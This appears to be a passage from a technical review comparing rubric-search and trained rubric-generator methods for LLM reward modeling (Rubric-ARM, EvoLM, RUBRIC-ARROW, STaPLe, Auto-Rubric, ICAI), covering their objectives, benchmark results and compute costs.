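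The estimate is noisy. Suppose that a single weight $\theta$ controls the choice between rubrics A and B, that $q(\text{A})=\sigma(\theta)=0.5$, and that the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. In 45% of samples, rubric A is drawn and the verdict is correct, which gives an estimate of +0.5. In 10%, rubric B is drawn and the verdict is correct, which gives −0.5. The remaining 45% give zero and have no effect. The average is +0.175, so training moves towards rubric A, but one sample in ten pushes $\theta$ the wrong way.

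### Rubric-ARM: training the generator and the judge in turn

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both parts of the model. Their method, Rubric-ARM, starts with two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, one as the generator and one as the judge. A warm-up stage trains them to imitate rubrics and judgements written by other language models. Rubric-ARM then alternates between two phases, three times over, with a fresh part of the labelled data each time:

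1. In the judge phase, the generator's weights stay fixed. It writes one rubric per prompt, which the method stores and reuses. The judge earns a reward for choosing the labelled response, plus a smaller formal reward for addressing every criterion before its verdict.
2. In the generator phase, the judge's weights stay fixed. The generator writes six rubrics for each prompt, the judge gives one verdict with each, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

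Both phases use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reduces noise by comparing each sample's reward with the average for the same prompt. When all six rubrics for a prompt earn the same reward, the comparison doesn't change the weights. If each rubric has a 90% chance of leading to the right verdict, all six will do so 53% of the time, so easy prompts soon contribute little.

Each rubric is specific to its prompt. For a question about whether a thumb war is violent, one requirement was that the response "must directly address whether a thumb war constitutes violence". Using that rubric, the judge rejected a response about armed conflict that two other judge models had failed to reject.

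The expected value of the 0-or-1 reward is $\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,a,b,r)$, which is exactly the label's probability in the latent-variable model. Rubric-ARM therefore needs no lower bound. But it maximises the average probability of the labels rather than the average log-probability, so it penalises confident mistakes less. Lowering a label's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the probability by 0.09 but the log-probability by 2.3.

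Xu and colleagues interpret the alternation as a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure for fitting latent-variable models. EM alternates between an E-step, which finds the probable values of the latent variable given the data, and an M-step, which refits the rest of the model to those values. They treat the generator phase as the E-step and the judge phase as the M-step. The match is loose, because a true E-step uses the label to work out which rubrics are probable for a given pair, while the generator has only the prompt. More simply, both phases try to raise the same objective, each by changing half of the weights. The objective could never fall if each phase found the best weights available to it, but this is not guaranteed in practice because the phases take noisy steps on different parts of the data.

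The judge phase comes first because Xu and colleagues expect the generator's gradient to be noisier early in training. If $u_r$ is the generator's score function and $p(r)$ is the chance of a correct verdict with rubric $r$, the variance of the generator's gradient estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big).$$

The first term comes from the judge's inconsistency and the second from differences between rubrics. In the poached-egg example they are 0.031 and 0.076. Xu and colleagues count only a term like the first in the variance of the judge's gradient, since the stored rubric doesn't change. They then prove that the generator's variance is larger. The proof relies on an assumption about the relative sizes of the two gradients, which they argue for but don't measure. The comparison seems uneven, because the judge's gradient also depends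 on which rubric the method happened to store, and their calculation leaves that variation out.

The better evidence for the order is that training the generator first lowered the average score over ten benchmarks from 74.8 to 72.4. But this result is less general than it looks, because one benchmark on precise instructions accounts for about 70% of the drop, and four of the ten scores rose.

Training the judge also makes the rubric harder to interpret as a cause of the label, because the judge can learn the annotators' preferences directly and reach the right verdict with a mediocre rubric.

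### EvoLM: a frozen judge and home-made labels

A frozen judge, one whose weights never change, removes that ambiguity. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, May 2026) uses a small frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters. A single copy of Qwen3-8B writes the rubrics under one prompt and acts as the *policy*, the model that answers users' questions, under another. Training switches between the two roles every 50 steps. The policy learns to write responses that score well under the rubrics, and the rubric generator learns to write rubrics that separate better responses from worse ones.

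The judge gives each response a score $J$ between 0 and 1 under the rubric. For a preferred response $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, Li and colleagues define the likelihood of the label as

$$p(a^+\succ a^- \mid x,r)=\sigma\big(J(x,r,a^+)-J(x,r,a^-)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rubric-based score in place of a reward model's. They use its logarithm as the reward for a rubric in the lower bound, and the untrained model's distribution over rubrics as $p(r \mid x)$. The KL penalty then discourages the generator from drifting far from rubrics the untrained model would write.

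In this form, the model gives the label a probability of at most 73%, even when the rubric separates the two responses perfectly, because the scores differ by at most 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. In practice, Li and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with the score gap, weighted at 0.7, plus 0.3 for a rubric in the required format. The log-likelihood rewards correcting a wrong ranking more than widening a correct one by the same amount, whereas the score gap rewards both equally. Li and colleagues also multiply the KL penalty, which has full weight in the bound, by 0.001. The derivation therefore motivates EvoLM's training objective, but EvoLM doesn't maximise the bound.

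Li and colleagues also say that maximising the bound brings the generator close to the true posterior over rubrics. But the posterior depends on the two responses and the label, and the generator is given neither. If two pairs share a prompt but different rubrics explain their labels, the generator can't match both posteriors, because it produces the same distribution over rubrics for both pairs.

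EvoLM's labels don't come from people. Li and colleagues construct pairs from the policy's own responses in three ways:

- A current response counts as better than one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier.
- A response to the real question counts as better than a response to a question that the model guessed from reading an answer.
- A response written with a rubric available counts as better than one written without it.

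The paper describes all three as active by default, but its table of ablations marks the first alone as the main configuration.

The first kind of label is partly circular. The policy is trained to score well under the rubrics, so its newer responses tend to score higher under them. If the policy learned to raise its scores from the small judge in a way that people dislike, the newer response would still be labelled better, and the generator would be rewarded for rubrics that favour it. This apparently did little harm in Li and colleagues' tests, where EvoLM's policy had the highest average score over twelve benchmarks. But the rubrics explain why a model's later responses differ from its earlier ones, which may have little to do with why people prefer one response to another. Li and colleagues note that the same likelihood works with an existing preference dataset, and that version would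 be the closer counterpart to a search for criteria.

The small judge influences what the generator learns to write. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the response correctly calculates the maximum area. The trained generator put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. A weak judge can check for a number more reliably than follow a derivation, so such criteria widen the score gap.

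### RUBRIC-ARROW: single scores from paired labels

A preference label compares two responses, but a developer often wants a score for one response alone. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use pairwise labels to train a rubric generator and a judge that produce such scores. As in Rubric-ARM, both start from Qwen3-8B and are trained alternately, with one frozen while the other is trained.

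The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the response's score is the weighted average of these decisions. With only a few yes-or-no criteria, ties are common. RUBRIC-ARROW breaks them by replacing each decision with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Suppose two responses each meet two of three equally weighted criteria. If the differences are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for the first response and 0.9, 0.2 and −0.8 for the second, their scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first ranks higher.

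Jiang and colleagues tested whether these differences are informative by replacing them with random ones. On the benchmark InfoBench, the judge's own probabilities turned 98 of 140 ties into correct verdicts, compared with 63 for random values. On IFBench the counts were 68 and 67 of 115, so the probabilities broke ties about as well as random values. But they preserved most of the verdicts that were already correct, while random values did not.

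In the judge phase, the judge scores each response several times, and the method compares each score with the other response's average. Suppose the preferred response receives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.5, and the rejected one receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The judge earns a reward for scoring the preferred response 0.7 and 0.5, because both exceed 0.4, and for scoring the rejected response 0.2 and 0.4, because both fall below 0.5. One preference label thus provides six rewards, four of them positive, each for a judgement of a single response.

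Comparing with an average is more reliable than comparing with a single score. If the true scores differ by $\Delta$ and each measurement has independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a comparison matches the label is

$$J_n=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of scores for each response, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ stands for the noise rather than the logistic function. When $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, this chance is 76% with one score per response and 81% with four, and it can't exceed 84% however many scores the judge gives.

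In the generator phase, the frozen judge scores both responses with the same rubric. The rubric's reward is 1 if the preferred response scores higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition. The penalty gives the generator a reason to drop useless criteria, which GEPA's acceptance rule does not. Jiang and colleagues prove that each phase, with the other part frozen, approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. That point may be a poor solution, and the proof doesn't cover alternating between the phases.

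The reinforcement-learning stage used only preference labels, but the warm-up before it also used synthetic rubrics and judgements from GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model. Some of the trained judge's ability to apply a rubric therefore comes from the warm-up.

### STaPLe: principles that connect a draft to a better response

The latent text can also explain how to improve a response instead of why one response beats another. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, call their method Self-Taught Principle Learning, or STaPLe. It starts with a prompt $x$, the model's first response $y^1$ and a reference response $y^G$. The latent variables are a principle $z$, such as "Directness", and a revised response $y^2$:

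$$p(y^G \mid x,y^1)=\sum_{y^2}\sum_{z}p(y^G \mid x,y^1,z,y^2)\,p(y^2,z \mid x,y^1;\theta).$$

The first factor is a fixed measure of how close the revision comes to the reference, and the second is the language model with weights $\theta$. Ramji and colleagues fit the model with an approximate form of EM. In the E-step, the language model receives the reference as a hint and writes several candidate principles. It then revises its first response under each principle without the reference. STaPLe keeps the revision closest to the reference if it is closer than the first response was, and otherwise discards the example. In the M-step, the model trains on the remaining sequences of first response, principle and revision. After four rounds, the model can propose a principle and revise its response without a reference.

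This E-step is closer to the textbook version than Rubric-ARM's, because the model has the reference when it writes the principle. However, the resulting "principle" could just restate the reference. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their prompt to discourage copying. They also test a version that merges the principles into a short list.

For that version, STaPLe clusters the thousands of principles by meaning, as in Inverse Constitutional AI. It then replaces each principle in the training data with its cluster's *medoid*, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. This restricts the posterior to a small set of texts, which people can read as a constitution. The model performed about as well with the medoids as with the original principles. But the training data kept the revisions written under the original principles, so the result may mean that the exact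 principle matters little once the revision exists.

By the fourth round, the constitution had shrunk to about half its original size or less, which Ramji and colleagues interpret as convergence on a stable set of principles. But the first round used 50,000 prompts and each later round used 10,000, so the constitution might have shrunk even without convergence.

STaPLe's principles don't explain preference labels the way a searched rubric is meant to. For preference datasets, STaPLe uses the response people chose as the reference and never uses the one they rejected. It measures closeness to the reference with ROUGE-L, which counts words that two texts share in the same order. STaPLe can therefore keep a principle because it leads to wording similar to the preferred response's, even if that wording had nothing to do with why people chose it.

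### Relaxing a sentence into a vector

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, use gradient descent to find the text itself, by way of a continuous stand-in. Their basic unit is a *predicate*, a statement such as "discusses the U.S. Election" that is true or false of a given text. A language model checks the predicate and returns 1 or 0, and a statistical model uses these values to sort texts into clusters or predict their classes. The predicate has no derivative, so Zhong and colleagues replace its value on a text $t$ with a dot product, $\tilde\phi\cdot e_t$. Here $e_t$ is the text's embedding and $\tilde\phi$ is an adjustable vector of length 1. Their algorithm works as follows:

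1. Adjust $\tilde\phi$ by gradient descent until the dot products fit the data well.
2. Sort a sample of texts by their dot products and ask a language model what distinguishes the texts at the top.
3. Test the suggested predicates on the texts and keep the five whose true-or-false values correlate best with the dot products.
4. Put each of the five into the statistical model and choose the one that fits best.
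5. Remove the least useful predicate in the model, find a new vector to take its place, and repeat.

The vector may not correspond to any sentence, a weakness it shares with virtual tokens. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a language model describe the vector, and they then test the description. Some meaning can still be lost. In a set of encyclopedia entries, the predicate closest to the true category "artist" was "music", with an F1 of only 0.37, while "sports" matched "athlete" with an F1 of 0.98.

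The vector helps find good candidates. On five clustering datasets, the full algorithm recovered the known categories with an average F1 of 0.64. When it tried randomly chosen suggestions instead of those that matched the vector, F1 fell to 0.56. Simply prompting a language model for predicates gave 0.27. These categories were mostly plain topics, which are probably easier to name than the reasons for a preference.

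Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena, but they classified the prompts rather than the responses. People preferred Llama-3-70B to Claude-3-Opus more often when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and less often when it contained code. These results describe when people prefer one model, but not what they liked about its responses.

The method could extend to pairs by using the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The probability of choosing $a$ would be $\sigma\big(w\,\tilde\phi\cdot(e_a-e_b)\big)$, where $w$ is an adjustable weight. This is a very simple reward model. A language model would then describe the direction $\tilde\phi$, and the ordinary test against labels would measure how much accuracy the description loses.

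All five methods use gradients, but they change different things:

| Method | What the gradient changes | What stays frozen | What the text should account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | Generator and judge, in turn | Whichever of the two isn't training | Which response the label marks as better |
| EvoLM | One model that writes rubrics and responses | Judge | Which of the model's own responses counts as better |
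| RUBRIC-ARROW | Generator and judge, in turn | Whichever of the two isn't training | Which response the label marks as better |
| STaPLe | One model that writes principles and revisions | Similarity measure | How to get closer to a reference response |
| Zhong and colleagues | A vector for each predicate, and numerical weights | All the language models | The cluster, class or date of a text |

### Search as a special case

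Search and training can share one objective. A search looks for a single rubric that makes all the labels probable, while training looks for weights that produce a suitable rubric for each prompt:

$$\text{search: }\max_{r}\sum_i\log p(o_i \mid x_i,a_i,b_i,r),\qquad \text{training: }\max_{\phi}\sum_i\log\sum_r p_\phi(r \mid x_i)\,p(o_i \mid x_i,a_i,b_i,r).$$

If the generator wrote the same rubric for every prompt, the second expression would reduce to the first. A search makes a *point estimate*, a single best guess, of a latent rubric shared by all the pairs, while a trained generator represents a distribution over rubrics for each prompt. Rubric-ARM and most searches count correct verdicts instead of using the log-probabilities in this formula.

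We can see how much this difference matters by adding a second pair to the poached-egg example. The prompt is "Capital of Australia? One word, please", and people preferred the shorter response. Rubric A, which favours detail, gives this label a probability of 0.2, and rubric B, which favours brevity, gives it 0.9.

| How the rubric is chosen | First label | Second label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
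| Rubric A for both prompts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Rubric B for both prompts | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| A separate coin toss for each pair | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Rubric A for the egg, rubric B for the capital | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| One rubric with an "if" clause | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The coin toss gives a higher likelihood than either fixed rubric, but it doesn't predict people's choices any better. In all three cases, the judge is right 55% of the time on average. The likelihood rises because tossing a coin for each pair avoids giving either pair a probability as low as 0.2. A single toss that settled the rubric for both pairs would leave the likelihood at 0.18. Matching the rubric to the prompt does improve the predictions, from 55% to 90% correct.

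A search can make the same improvement with a rubric such as "Select the more detailed response, but if the user asks for a short answer, select the shorter one". This rubric reaches 0.81 if the judge applies the relevant half as reliably as it would apply rubric A or B alone. The rewriting step in ICAI+ adds exceptions of this kind. In principle, any rule for matching rubrics to prompts could be written as a list of "if" clauses, but with thousands of kinds of prompt, the list would exceed any sensible length limit and the judge would have to find the right clause each time.

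A trained generator avoids the long list because it stores the rule in its weights, where nobody can read it. We can read the rubrics it writes, but each applies to a single prompt. The thumb-war rubric, for example, lists what a good answer to that question must cover, but we can learn very little from it about what the annotators valued in general.

A generator also can't resolve a disagreement when the standard depends on the annotator rather than the text. If two people give opposite labels to the same pair, the probabilities of those labels add to 1, so the likelihood of both can't exceed 0.25. The generator comes close to that limit by writing each person's rubric about half the time. In this case the distribution over rubrics does reflect a real difference between people.

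The two approaches also differ in what the model is given when it writes criteria. The proposer in Inverse Constitutional AI gets both responses and the label, so its criteria are rough samples from the posterior for that pair. A rubric generator gets only the prompt, and STaPLe's model gets the reference during training but not afterwards. This suggests combining the approaches by using a trained generator to propose criteria and a search to test them on all the labels. Criteria as specific as "the answer is 144" would fail the coverage test, so the search would first have to merge or rewrite them into more general statements, much as STaPLe replaces thousands of principles with a few medoids.

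## Fit and cost compared

A trained generator can write a different rubric for every prompt, but training one takes far more labels and computing than a search. The extra labels and computing are worthwhile only if the generator's rubrics reproduce more of people's choices. Developers have mostly tested each kind of method against others of the same kind, so comparing the two requires combining results from several papers.

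### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would run both methods on the same labels, give both sets of rubrics to the same judge, and score them on the same held-out pairs. It would also match the compute used to find each rubric and to reach each verdict, since a majority of ten votes is usually more accurate than a single vote. Finally, it would report the judge's accuracy with no rubric, since only the gain over that baseline is due to the rubric.

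None of the four closest papers runs both a search and latent-variable training under these conditions. Xie and colleagues and Findeis and colleagues compare searched rubrics with reward models, while Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare trained generators with prompted rubrics and other trained models. Someone could fill this gap fairly simply by running Auto-Rubric on the labels that Rubric-ARM trains on, then giving the resulting rubric to both Rubric-ARM's trained judge and an untrained copy.

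### Seventy pairs against 26 million

Xie and colleagues claim that Auto-Rubric performs as well with 70 preference pairs as a reward model trained on 26 million. Their main evidence comes from RewardBench2, a benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25%. The table gives accuracy on this and three other benchmarks. The judge is Qwen3-8B, and Skywork is a family of reward models.

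| System | RewardBench | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 92.9% | 74.4% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric | 93.5% | 80.9% | 88.3% | 75.7% | 84.6% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 83.4% | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues calculate that their method needs about 370,000 times less data than the first Skywork model. But the judge with no rubric has almost the same average as that model and uses no preference pairs, so most of the apparent data efficiency comes from Qwen3-8B's earlier training. On RM-Bench, the judge with a rubric leads the reward model by 5.7 points, but the rubric accounts for only 1.4 of them. On RewardBench2, the judge trails by 3.8 points without the rubric, which adds 6.5 points and puts it ahead.

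The gain on RewardBench2 was consistent across five searches on different samples of HelpSteer3, with the judge averaging 80.8% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Showing the judge some labels does not by itself explain the gain, since putting five labelled pairs in the prompt lowered its score to 72.6%. The comparison with the reward model isn't matched for compute. On RewardBench2 the judge reasons in writing and takes a majority of ten votes, whereas a reward model scores each response in one pass. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also wrote the rubric.

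The abstract compares Auto-Rubric with the weaker of the two Skywork models. The other, built on Llama-3.1-8B, has a higher average score than any rubric-guided judge in the paper, including Claude 4 Sonnet. The results of a search also depend on its judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8% on RewardBench2 as a judge with no rubric and 45.4% with one, while the reward model built on it scored 86.5%. Training can add abilities that a judge lacks, rather than just directing the ones it already has, as a rubric does.

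Labels may not even be necessary for much of the gain. Xie and colleagues also tested a hand-written prompt adapted from the Arena-Hard benchmark, along with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). These are the RewardBench2 scores for six judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Hand-written prompt | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
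| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 86.9% |

The average gain on this benchmark is 3.8 points for the hand-written prompt, 4.3 for ICAI and 4.7 for Auto-Rubric. The hand-written prompt uses no preference pairs, yet it provides about four-fifths of Auto-Rubric's gain and beats Auto-Rubric with two of the six judges. Auto-Rubric's lead is larger over all four benchmarks, where its average gain is 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 for ICAI and 1.0 for the hand-written prompt.

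RewardBench2 is also an imperfect test of whether a rubric captures what people like. Its six subsets include mathematics, factual accuracy and exact instructions, where a response can be right or wrong regardless of anyone's taste. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Auto-Rubric's gain was 25.5 points on ties (which Xie and colleagues describe as ambiguous cases), 10.3 on safety, 8.8 on factual accuracy and 5.6 on exact instructions. It was below one point on the other two subsets. A rubric with instructions to verify names, numbers and dates could well produce such gains without describing anybody's preferences.

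The source of the labels made little difference either. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, rubrics derived from human choices in HelpSteer3 averaged 84.6% over the four benchmarks, and those derived from GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback averaged 84.4%. Xie and colleagues interpret this as robustness. The similar scores also suggest that the rubrics mostly contain general advice about good answers, which a capable model could have written without either dataset. A better test of fit would be how much the full rubric improves the judge's accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 labels, which their main results don't include.

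### A search and a reward model with the same few labels

Findeis and colleagues came closer to a matched test by giving the same labels to ICAI and PairRM, a small reward model with 400 million parameters. They fine-tuned PairRM for up to five passes through the search pairs, holding out a few to choose the best version. GPT-4o applied ICAI's rubrics.

| AlpacaEval labels | Pairs (search / test) | ICAI with GPT-4o | PairRM as released | PairRM after fine-tuning |
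|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 / 65 | 68.5% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Flipped | 65 / 65 | 66.4% | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| Flipped | 324 / 324 | 61.5% | 37.3% | 50.0% |

ICAI and the fine-tuned reward model differ by half a pair on the original labels, but ICAI does far better on the flipped labels. A model fine-tuned on few labels learns slowly when they contradict its earlier training, whereas a sentence in the prompt can reverse GPT-4o's behaviour at once.

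This advantage partly reflects the choice of test. Reversing the released PairRM's answers would score 62.7% on the larger set of flipped labels and beat ICAI, as would reversing GPT-4o's. PairRM is also much smaller than GPT-4o, so the comparison changes both the model and the method. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same pairs would separate their effects.

The reward model also seems to improve with more labels. A second table in the paper gives the fine-tuned PairRM 46.6% in the 65-pair experiment, instead of 38.5%. No number of correct answers out of 65 gives 46.6%, but 151 out of 324 does, so the figure probably describes the model fine-tuned on the small set and tested on the large one. If so, PairRM's accuracy on the large test set rose from 37.3% with no labels to 46.6% with 65 labels and 50.0% with 324. ICAI shows no such rise, perhaps because five short criteria can't hold much of the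 information that more labels add. Findeis and colleagues accept that a reward model with extensive data may outperform their method.

### What training adds to a prompted rubric

The papers on trained generators use a different baseline, usually a model that is prompted to write rubrics without being trained for it. Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM on ten benchmark categories. The table gives the average across all ten and the results for two of them, HelpSteer3 and the RewardBench2 subset on exact instructions. Rubric-RM is an earlier system whose generator and judge learned only by imitation, much like Rubric-ARM's warm-up stage. Of the commercial models, GPT-4.1-Mini writes the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives the verdicts.

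| System | Average of ten | HelpSteer3 | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for rubric and verdict | 58.9% | 61.8% | 21.9% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1% | 67.0% | 34.4% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Commercial judge, no rubric | 64.9% | 70.3% | 13.2% |
| Commercial judge with commercial rubric | 71.3% | 71.4% | 42.5% |

Rubric-ARM beats the prompted version of its own base model by 15.9 points. Rubric-RM already achieves 11.2 points of that gain, so imitating other models' rubrics and judgements probably matters more than the reinforcement learning that follows. The gain combines the effects of the generator and the judge. Xu and colleagues would have to train the same judge on the same labels without rubrics to measure how much the rubrics contribute. Their table includes no prompt optimiser, so it doesn't show whether a search could have found equally good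 rubrics.

The HelpSteer3 column is the closest to preference reconstruction, and the differences there are smaller. Reinforcement learning adds 2.8 points to Rubric-RM's score, which is still slightly below that of the commercial judge without a rubric. A rubric raises that judge's score by 29.3 points on exact instructions but by only 1.1 on human preferences. Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt contains requirements that a judge can check.

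Rubric-ARM matched 63.2% of the preferences in a creative writing benchmark, compared with 60.3% for Rubric-RM and 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus. Taste matters more in this benchmark, and none of the tested models had trained on similar data. All three scores are much closer to the 50% expected by chance than to full agreement.

Li and colleagues measured how often EvoLM's rubrics led a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to the right answer on RewardBench2. They also trained a policy with each system's scores and averaged its results on twelve benchmarks.

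| Source of the scores | RewardBench2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from prompted Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Rubrics from prompted GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1% | 67.5% |
| Skywork reward model, no rubric | 86.4% | 59.7% |

EvoLM reports in its abstract that its rubrics beat GPT-4.1's by 25.7%, a relative difference equal to 9.4 percentage points. Rubric-ARM scores another 10 points higher, which makes sense because EvoLM has to make its own labels. The reward model scores far higher than every rubric method.

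The order changes when the scores are used to train a policy. The reward model produces the worst policy, which Li and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation, where a policy learns to earn high scores without writing better responses. Evidently, a method that reproduces preferences better does not always train a better policy. But most of the twelve benchmarks test mathematics, code, reasoning or knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended writing, the policies trained with prompted rubrics scored 45.9% and 45.5%, and EvoLM's policy scored 42.2%.

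EvoLM's RewardBench2 scores can't be compared with those for Auto-Rubric. When Li and colleagues gave EvoLM's rubrics to the larger Qwen3-8B judge, it scored 62.4%, up from 39.7% with prompted rubrics. The same model scored 74.4% with no rubric in Xie and colleagues' tests, which used a majority of ten votes. EvoLM's judge scores each response separately, which makes it harder to rank responses of similar quality. The main comparison doesn't include a judge with no rubric, which might have done better than one with EvoLM's rubrics.

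### Search and training in similar settings

Two papers allow one indirect comparison between a search and latent-variable training. Xie et al. and Xu et al. each used their rubric system to label pairs of responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model without a separate reward model. Both papers take their baseline results from the same earlier study. The figures are win rates against a fixed opponent, and the controlled versions correct for style or length.

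| Source of labels for DPO | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |
| Rubric-ARM | 57.8% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 42.5% |

Rubric-ARM leads Auto-Rubric in every column, by 0.3 to 4.3 points. The judges and DPO settings differed, so the lead may not be due to the rubrics. The lead is also small for a system that trains two models on many more labels. Both rubric systems beat the reward model once the benchmarks control for style or length, which suggests that their labels favor long or heavily formatted answers less than the reward model's do.

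Agrawal and colleagues made a better-matched comparison outside preference data by running GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same six tasks they used to test GEPA. GEPA scored about 6% higher on average and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt at an example. Software can check the answers to most of these tasks, and a failed attempt often reveals what went wrong, whereas a preference label contains only one bit and may be wrong. The results show that searching over text can be more efficient than changing weights, but the same may not hold for reconstructing people's choices.

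### The cost of finding a rubric

Testing candidates is the main expense of a search. Suppose we have 324 labelled pairs for an ICAI-style search and another 324 for the test. The annotator model votes on 100 criteria, ten per call. It judges each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, because some models favour a response for its position. When Xu and colleagues reversed the order of every pair in one benchmark, the accuracy of the judge RRM-7B rose from 29.6% to 75.8%.

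| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Propose criteria, with two prompts per pair | 648 |
| Vote on 100 criteria, ten per call, in both orders | 6,480 |
| Test the final rubric in both orders | 648 |
| Test the judge without a rubric in both orders | 648 |
| Total | 8,424 |

Voting takes 77% of the calls. Testing one criterion per call, as ICAI+ does, would raise voting calls to 64,800. Auto-Rubric avoids voting because it checks each rubric only on its own pair. Each draft or revision takes one call to write and one to check, so 70 pairs need at most 1,540 calls for a first draft and ten revisions each. Since 86% of first drafts pass, the actual total is probably below 350.

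Such searches cost little money. Findeis and colleagues estimate that one run on AlpacaEval, with 65 pairs for the search and 65 for the test, cost about $2.20 in fees for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They put the whole project at about $157, including failed runs and experiments left out of the paper.

In training, Rubric-ARM generates 20 pieces of text for each labelled pair: one rubric and seven judgements in its judge phase, then six rubrics and six verdicts in its generator phase. The search above makes the same number of voting calls per pair, but training uses many more pairs, so its total is much larger. Xu and colleagues don't state how many pairs they used, but their data comes from OpenRubrics, which Xie and colleagues put at 35,700 pairs. If Rubric-ARM used all of them, it would generate 714,000 pieces of text, and it would also need the computation to update two models with 8 billion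 parameters each.

EvoLM also generates a lot of text. It uses about 271,000 prompts and trains the policy for 500 steps. For each question in a policy step, the model writes a rubric and eight responses, and the judge scores all eight. The rubric steps are in addition to this.

An ordinary reward model generates no text during training, but it may process far more data. The Skywork model in the first table trained on 26 million pairs, or 52 million responses, using 64 H800 GPUs, as Xie and colleagues report. Xu and colleagues don't report their hardware, so we can't convert Rubric-ARM's samples into a comparable amount of compute.

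### The cost of each verdict

The order of costs can reverse once a system is in use, because a fixed rubric needs a language model for every verdict. The next table counts the tokens, or word fragments, that each system processes for one pair. It assumes a 50-token prompt, two 400-token responses, a 100-token fixed rubric or a 200-token generated one, and a 300-token explanation where the judge writes one. It leaves out the judge's general instructions.

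| System | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 900 | 0 |
| Fixed rubric, one-word verdict | 950 | 1 |
| Fixed rubric, verdict with explanation | 950 | 300 |
| Generated rubric, verdict with explanation | 1,100 | 500 |
| Fixed rubric, ten votes with explanations | 9,500 | 3,000 |

Generating text is usually slower than reading it, because a model produces tokens one after another but can read them in parallel. A judge that applies a fixed rubric and gives a one-word verdict therefore takes little more computing time than a reward model of the same size. Most of the extra time goes to explanations and repeated votes. Comparing each pair of responses in both orders also doubles the judge's work, which a reward model avoids by scoring each response separately.

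Xu and colleagues compared how long several judges took to give 100 verdicts. Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds, although it runs two models. Rubric-RM, which writes longer rubrics, took 105 seconds. RM-R1, a family of judges that reason at length without a separate rubric generator, took between 171 and 382 seconds. JudgeLRM, which gives shorter judgements, took 26 seconds. Most of the times for systems other than Rubric-ARM come from an earlier paper, which may have used different hardware, so only the large differences are informative. None of the timed systems was a scalar reward model.

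The compute required also depends on the number of responses per prompt. To rank eight responses, a reward model makes eight passes, but a judge that compares every pair in both orders needs 56 verdicts. When training a policy, Xu and colleagues compare each new response with a single reference response, which reduces the total to 16 verdicts for eight responses. The generator also uses less compute per response in this setting, because one rubric serves every response to the same prompt.

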